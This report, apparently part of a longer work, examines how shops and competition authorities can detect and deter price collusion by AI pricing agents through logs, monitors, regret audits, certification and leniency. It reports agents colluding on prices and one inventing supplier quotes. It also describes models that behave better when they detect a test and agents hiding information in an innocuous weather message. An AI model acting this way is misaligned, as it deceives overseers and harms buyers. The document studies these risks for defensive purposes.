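A complete log contains every message the agent sent or received, every price it set, the data it saw, its notes and reasoning, and the versions of the model and prompt. The surrounding software should write the log, because an agent's own notes may be wrong or incomplete. *Institutional AI* used a log that let the system add entries but never change old ones. This would make a shop's records more convincing in court.

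Somebody has to read the logs for them to prevent anything. A search for competitors' names and terms such as "price floor" can find explicit deals quickly, since agents usually negotiate in plain language. Prompers and colleagues also suggest using other AI systems as "compliance agents". Andon Labs' experience suggests giving such a monitor the full record. The leniency of the office shop's AI chief executive is a reason to run the monitor on a different model from the agent it checks.

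Tacit collusion may leave no such evidence, even in the agent's reasoning. In a September 2026 study of nine models, Lee and Park compared what each agent wrote about the influences on its prices with the influences they found by statistical analysis of those prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account, yet it still charged more than the competitive price, with a profit gain of 0.56 in markets with two sellers and 0.27 in markets with three.

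The nine models showed no significant link between accurate reasoning and collusion, but this is weaker evidence because a comparison of so few models could detect only a strong link. Still, one model whose stated reasoning is accurate and which overcharges anyway is enough to show that reading the reasoning is not enough to detect all collusive pricing. It can catch some cases, since the most collusive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally priced cooperatively when it stated a cooperative aim. An owner who finds such a statement should act on it, but should not treat its absence as proof that the agent is not colluding.

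Lee and Park recommend checking the prices as well, which requires data from the whole market. A shop can record its rival's posted prices but rarely knows the rival's sales or costs, so it cannot calculate the competitive price. But it can use its log to replay an old decision with a different rival price and see how its agent responds. The shop would still need to interpret the result carefully, because an agent that matches prices without colluding can look like one that colludes.

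### An address that someone answers

An agent needs somewhere to report a rival's proposal or an instruction it thinks is illegal. Prompers and colleagues recommend clear procedures for raising and resolving such problems. In practice, this means naming a person who replies within a set time and can switch the agent off. The management address in Vending-Bench is an example of what to avoid, because it never led to any intervention.

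Only a few incidents suggest that this helps. In one, the vending agent cancelled its "happy hour" orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. Suppliers and customers should also have the address, because outsiders may notice a problem first, as the recipients of spam did in Bottleneck Labs' trial.

An agent can report only what it recognises as a problem. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that price coordination was allowed because it found no rule against it, so an agent's instructions should list what to report. Tacit collusion may not involve any single event to report.

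### A set of controls for one water shop

Suppose the owner of one of the two water shops wants to use an agent and can spend about two hours a week supervising it.

| Control | Against explicit collusion | Against tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Never discuss prices, customers or products with another seller, and report any attempt | Set prices independently, and remember that lower prices sell more |
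| Test before launch | 50 runs with emailed offers, rejecting any agent that accepts one | 50 runs of at least 600 rounds against varied rivals, with prices ending near the competitive level |
| Contact and data | Email only to approved suppliers and customers, with rivals' messages sent to the owner | No access to the other shop's price history |
| Price bounds | $1.55 to $1.90, moving with the wholesale cost | The same |
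| Human approval | Every new contact and contract | Any price more than 10% above its level three months earlier |
| Weekly or monthly check | Search all messages for the rival's name each week | Compare both shops' prices with the wholesale cost each month |
| Escalation | The owner answers within a day and refuses any proposal in writing | The owner pauses price rises that nobody can explain |

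The owner or a vendor would have to run the tests in a simple simulation to keep them affordable. If the agent sells near cost, as GPT-5-mini did, the owner should soften the instruction or choose another model before launch. Withholding the rival's prices is the most doubtful control in the table. An owner who wants to match price cuts could check the rival's price once a week and give it to the agent.

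The controls against explicit collusion cost the shop little and protect it from a possible $120,000 award. The controls against tacit collusion are harder to justify to an owner who cares only about profit. With a $1.90 price ceiling, the shop's profit at its usual sales is at most $200 a week, compared with $500 at a price of $2.50. If the agents reach $2.50 without an agreement, the owner can lawfully keep the extra profit.

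## What public authorities can require and check

Unlike a single shop, a competition authority can collect both sellers' records, compare thousands of markets and set rules for everyone in them. These tools work much better against explicit deals than against tacit collusion. No general law in the United States, the EU or the UK yet requires a shop to certify its pricing agent or keep the agent's messages. Requiring shops to keep those messages, with audits where prices look suspicious, would probably do the most good for its cost.

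### Screening prices across markets

A screen is a statistical search for markets that deserve a closer look. An authority might search for prices that rise when costs do not, or that suddenly stop varying. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes electricity regulators that routinely check bids for unusually similar prices, and procurement authorities that use machine learning to flag suspicious tenders. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that it is screening for algorithmic collusion.

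Screens produce many false alarms because most markets have no cartel. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 local markets, and 100 of them have a cartel. A screen that catches 80% of cartels and wrongly flags 5% of the other markets would flag 80 markets with a cartel and 495 without one. About six in seven flagged markets would have no cartel, so a flag justifies asking for records but not imposing a fine.

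Some coordination cannot be detected from any one firm's prices. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, study auctions in which the highest bid wins. Suppose two agents each bid a random amount between $0 and $100. If the bids are independent, the winning bid averages about $67. If the two bids always match, it averages $50, yet each agent's own record looks the same in both cases. A test that examines one bidder at a time cannot detect this coordination, however much data it uses.

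Agents can bid alike without a plan, because copies of one model react alike. Xu and colleagues ran auctions with agents built on 20 models. After accounting for public information, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of agents on the same model, and almost zero between those of agents on different models. That link is weak, but even a strong one could be hard to find. In 24 days of real bids from an auction market on the Ethereum blockchain, ordinary pairs of bidders already bid so similarly that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect only correlations above roughly 0.50 to 0.81.

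Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities count the independent operators in a market. When the researchers traced 40 bidding names to 23 operators, a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled. Four water shops whose agents all belong to one contractor may likewise compete less than four shops with independent agents would.

### The regret audit

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing a seller's own pricing record. A seller that is competing should make any price cut that would raise its profit, given its rivals' prices. One that repeatedly passes up such cuts may be colluding, even if it never communicated with its rivals.

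The audit measures regret, which is the extra profit per period that the seller would have made by replacing each price it used with the best alternative, while rivals' prices stayed the same:

regret = the highest possible average of [(new price − cost) × sales at new price − (old price − cost) × sales at old price]

Suppose a water shop charges $2.50 and makes $500 a week. It would have made $810 at $2.40, so its regret is at least $310 a week. If it charges $1.70, no other price would have earned more, so its regret is zero. The calculation leaves out the price war that a cut might start, because fear of that war can be what stops colluding sellers from cutting prices.

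The audit has five steps:

1. In every period, the agent's software records the price, the quantity sold and the probability it gave to each possible price.
2. The auditor estimates sales at the prices the agent did not charge. This is possible only if the agent sometimes picks prices at random. Suppose it has a 5% chance of charging $2.40 and sells 900 bottles in a week when it does. The auditor counts 900 / 0.05 = 18,000 bottles for that week and zero for the other weeks, which averages 900 over 20 weeks.
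3. For each price the agent used, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement and adds up the gains.
4. The auditor repeats this for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest regret, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the regulator's target.

An authority can do all this without the agent's code, the rival's records or an estimate of the competitive price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends legally requiring low regret of this kind, partly because firms could then keep their code secret. Almost any agent could produce the necessary record if extra software occasionally replaced its price with a random one.

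A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but a colluding seller could pass it. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise buyers with little to spend. It charges them $0.30 and colludes with its rival to charge everyone else $0.66. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the simpler audit. The full audit examines the $0.66 sales separately and shows that charging $0.60 would have earned more from those buyers.

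The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Suppose a seller chooses among five prices, gives each at least a 2% chance, and has a target regret of 5% of the highest price. By the paper's formula, at 95% confidence, it needs about 90 million pricing decisions before it can pass, however hard it competes. An agent that repriced once an hour would need about 10,000 years. A large website that sets a separate price for each visitor might make that many decisions, but a water shop could not. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) replaces the requirement to try every price with a worst-case assumption about untried ones. A shop would still have to vary its prices enough to show that cutting them would not have raised its profit.

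A colluding shop could also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs. If a bottle cost the shop $2.30, it would make a profit of $100 a week at $2.50 and only $90 at $2.40, so $2.50 would look competitive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that simulated Q-learning sellers with high prices passed when the auditor allowed a wide range of costs. The regulator would therefore need to see the shop's invoices.

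Incompetent agents would fail a test based on regret even if they harmed nobody. Anthropic's office shop had high regret when it sold metal cubes below cost, though its customers benefited. A regulator could avoid this error by counting only the regret from missed price cuts. Mistakes also make collusion harder to find. Xu and colleagues show that coordinated bidders in a noisy market may have no more regret than honest ones.

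### Tests on a frozen copy, and certification

An authority could instead demand copies of both sellers' agents and test them. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) give the frozen copies every possible pair of past prices, record what each would charge next, and draw an arrow from the old pair to the new one. If the agents compete, most arrows lead straight to the price where they settle. If they punish price cuts, many arrows lead first to a pair of low prices and then back to the high price. In a small game with nine pairs of prices, all nine led straight to the final price in a competitive example, and two did in a collusive one.

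Among 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning agents, three features of these maps correlated with how collusive the profits were, at 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. This is useful evidence, but the method misses agents that respond to a price cut with a permanent price war, which is the rule the two water shops followed in the earlier example. It also requires agents to respond to each pair of prices in a fixed way. A language model with months of notes does not, so the method does not yet work for most of the agents discussed here.

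Certification would require an agent to pass tests before it could set prices. These could follow the same principles as the tests a shop runs privately. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent could move from simulation to a small real-world trial before full use.

Hartline and colleagues object that a test covers only a tiny share of the situations an agent will meet, and that a seller could hide collusion during testing. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. The objection is stronger now because some newer language models detect when they are being tested and behave better.

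A certificate covering only a model and its prompt would also be too narrow. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine how a business deploys the model, because the data it receives and how often it reprices can determine whether prices stay high. Each business might then need its own certificate, and a new one after every update. At the prices Garra paid, 50 runs of 600 rounds would cost about $125, but a realistic simulation with a leading model could cost $40,000.

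Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose attaching a small monitoring program, called a pricing wrapper, to each pricing algorithm to keep the algorithm's regret low. Authorities could certify the wrapper once and let shops change the agent it monitors. This looks cheaper than certifying every agent, though the wrapper would have to work with the limited data a small shop has.

### Identifiers and records

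An agent identifier would be a registered code that links an agent to its deployer, operator, vendor and model version. The agent's software would attach the code to every email it sends and every price it sets. An authority could then see that one contractor runs both water shops' agents, or that prices rose the week both shops switched models. The code should link to a person or company so that replacing the agent does not erase its history.

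A shop could avoid registration by running an unregistered agent and having an employee type in the prices it chooses. Identifiers would therefore work better on marketplaces, which can refuse access to unregistered agents, than for shops that sell through their own websites.

Records are more useful than identifiers for proving an explicit deal. A law could require businesses to keep the complete logs that a careful business would keep anyway, and set a minimum period for keeping them. Two shops' logs can also confirm each other, because an email from one shop's agent to the other's should appear in both. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a note for the OECD, reports an argument that opaque AI may justify audit rights and compulsory documentation instead of new bans.

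Even complete logs may not reveal every deal between agents. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. An auditor who read that message in the logs might miss the hidden information. So far, though, the agents that fixed prices in business simulations have mostly done so in plain language.

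### Markets that make coordination harder

Authorities and marketplaces can also change what sellers know about one another. Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, delayed or combined market data, and changing pseudonyms. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. Public buyers such as schools can buy supplies this way, but shops can't sell this way because they have to show customers a price.

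*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information their algorithms use. This supports limiting the data those algorithms may use. Yet the formula for when undercutting is profitable implies that hiding price cuts should barely matter. A shop that discounts future profit by 10% a year would do better by cooperating even if its rival had only a 1% chance of noticing a cut each week. But hiding rivals' prices did lower prices in experiments, probably because the agents struggled to settle on a common price.

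New competitors can also bring prices down. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012. All three then launched low-cost brands. An authority can therefore lower prices by making it easier to open a shop, without having to prove how the existing shops' agents behaved.

### Leniency when the informer is software

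Leniency programmes forgive the first cartel member to confess, so every member has a reason to confess before the others. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The CMA's updated policy covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it offers individuals up to £250,000 for information about cartels.

An agent gains nothing from immunity, so ordinary leniency has to give people a reason to report collusion. For example, a water shop's owner might find emails showing that the shop's agent colluded with a competitor's agent, stop the agent, and take the log to the authority before the competitor's owner does. This could work rather well because the evidence is already in writing. A contractor who reads the logs might also report the collusion for a reward.

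Idowu and colleagues also consider leniency for the agents themselves. A marketplace could spare the first agent that breaks a collusive pattern and hands over its records, and give smaller benefits to later informers. It could also run agents that don't trade and earn rewards only for detecting collusion.

One version, by Banerjee, protects the first seller to cut its price. Suppose a water shop cuts its price to $2.40 and the other shop retaliates by charging $1.70, which reduces the first shop's profit from $500 a week to $100. The marketplace would make up the $400 difference. If both shops know this, retaliation is no longer a threat, so each has reason to cut first, and in theory the marketplace never has to pay. In practice, the marketplace would have to distinguish retaliation from an attempt to win back customers, which is hard because both involve cutting prices.

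Agents paid to inform might also file false reports. Claude Opus 5.5 invented supplier quotes to get a discount, so a similar agent might invent evidence against a rival to earn a reward. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could take turns colluding and reporting in order to collect the benefits. An authority should therefore check any report against the other shop's log. Leniency does little against tacit collusion, because the agents may hold no evidence of it and their owners have no fine to escape.

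### Penalties for an agent that can be copied

Idowu and colleagues list three kinds of penalty for agents: lowering the score an agent is trained to maximise, removing tools such as messaging, and excluding it from a market. They acknowledge that an owner can easily evade all three. If a marketplace bans "Model A", the owner can make a small change and return with "Model A.1". Banning every version of a widely used model would punish thousands of shops that did nothing wrong.

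The penalty should therefore apply to the business. A marketplace could bar a shop from automated pricing for six months, whichever agent it uses. The World Bank already does something similar when it bars colluding companies from its projects for a set period.

*Institutional AI* provides the best test so far of penalties inside a simulated market. Its monitoring program could warn sellers, fine them or suspend them from the market for several rounds. Sellers that stopped dividing the market earned credits towards smaller fines. Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 out of 4, and it fell in all six pairings of models. Strong or severe collusion still occurred in 24% of runs, down from 71%.

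A real authority would probably achieve less. The program evaluated sellers with the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so the program and the researchers would both have missed sellers that coordinated in another way. The first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average, while cartel cases usually take years. The researchers also acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

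### What the law requires now

Authorities can demand a shop's existing records during an investigation, but a shop that never saved its agent's messages has little to hand over. The new state laws in California and New York restrict some uses of shared pricing software but do not create a general duty to log or certify agents. Since November 2025, New York has also required many sellers to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data.

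The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but ordinary selling and pricing agents are not in that class. The class covers a list of uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in regulated products such as machinery. The only consumer pricing on the list is for life and health insurance.

A shop's agent would still generally count as high-risk if it also screened job applicants or decided which customers may buy on credit. The business would then have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties would apply to the hiring or credit decisions, but not to the price of water.

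The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the high-risk duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has an unusual power that could be used against tacit collusion. After a market investigation, it may be able to order changes without showing that the firms had any understanding, tacit or explicit. An investigation can take more than a year, so this power suits a national industry better than two shops selling water.

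### What authorities have said about agents

Competition authorities increasingly mention agents but have mostly relied on existing law. In July 2025, a senior European Commission official confirmed that several cartel investigations involved algorithmic pricing, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. In March 2026, another official, McCallum, said a large-scale exercise had picked up "what look to be some red flags", according to the regulatory news service MLex. Neither official identified a case against an autonomous agent. The Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has said the risk of agents colluding on their own initiative requires "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*.

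France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its opinion *AI agents* on 17 July 2026. It reports concerns that collusion could arise if agents begin to negotiate prices. It recommends making full use of existing rules, trying non-binding guidance before new legislation, and making any new rules at EU level.

The OECD, like Prompers and colleagues, focuses on what a firm could have foreseen or prevented. Thiemann adds that authorities may need to examine a firm's design choices and oversight instead of relying only on evidence of intent. In October 2025, the OECD published a survey of G7 authorities' work on algorithmic pricing. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued report on algorithmic pricing*, the risks the authorities identified include algorithms that support ordinary price-fixing and hub-and-spoke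 arrangements.

The CMA has given more practical advice than most authorities, including a suggestion to test language-model pricing tools with differently worded prompts. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the CMA's new power to enforce consumer law directly also covers what agents do. US agencies have acted mainly through individual cases and statements that companies remain responsible for their agents. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage shows that these agencies can obtain outside monitoring of pricing software, but only one company at a time.

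### Three arrangements compared

Authorities could keep relying on enforcement after the harm, require records and audit some of them, or require certification before launch.

| | Enforcement after the fact | Mandatory records with audits | Prior certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a shop | None until an investigation | Low for logging, higher during an audit | About $125 to $40,000 in model fees per test, repeated after changes |
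| What it misses | Most cartels and nearly all tacit collusion | Deals made outside the logs and much tacit collusion | Agents that behave better in tests or change later |
| Burden on innocent shops | Small | Every shop keeps logs, and some face audits | Competitive agents may fail or wait for approval |
| Enforceability | Familiar powers, but often little evidence | Easy to check that logs exist, harder to check that they are complete | Easy to check a certificate, harder to find unregistered agents |

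Enforcement after the fact leaves honest businesses alone and requires no new agency, which is a good argument for it while few businesses let agents set prices unsupervised. But authorities probably detect only about one cartel in five, and an agent's messages may be gone by the time they investigate.

Mandatory records address that problem directly. Storing text costs very little, and an explicit deal is easy to prove once an auditor finds it. Random audits alone would deter few shops, because an authority that checked 2% of them a year would miss most cartels. Auditing the markets flagged by a screen would work better. In the example of 10,000 markets, the authority would examine 575 and could catch up to 80 of the 100 cartels. The drawbacks of mandatory records are that every shop would have to keep sensitive business information secure, and a dishonest owner could avoid leaving a record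 by making deals by telephone.

Certification takes place before buyers lose money, and it could address tacit collusion, which often cannot be proved from logs. But its costs would fall hardest on small shops, which might give up agents that would have lowered prices. Owners and courts might also trust a certificate more than the tests justify. The case for certification is stronger when a vendor sells one standard agent to thousands of shops, because the vendor can spread the cost and an error would affect many buyers. The vendor's certificate should lapse for any shop that changes the agent's instructions or the data it receives.
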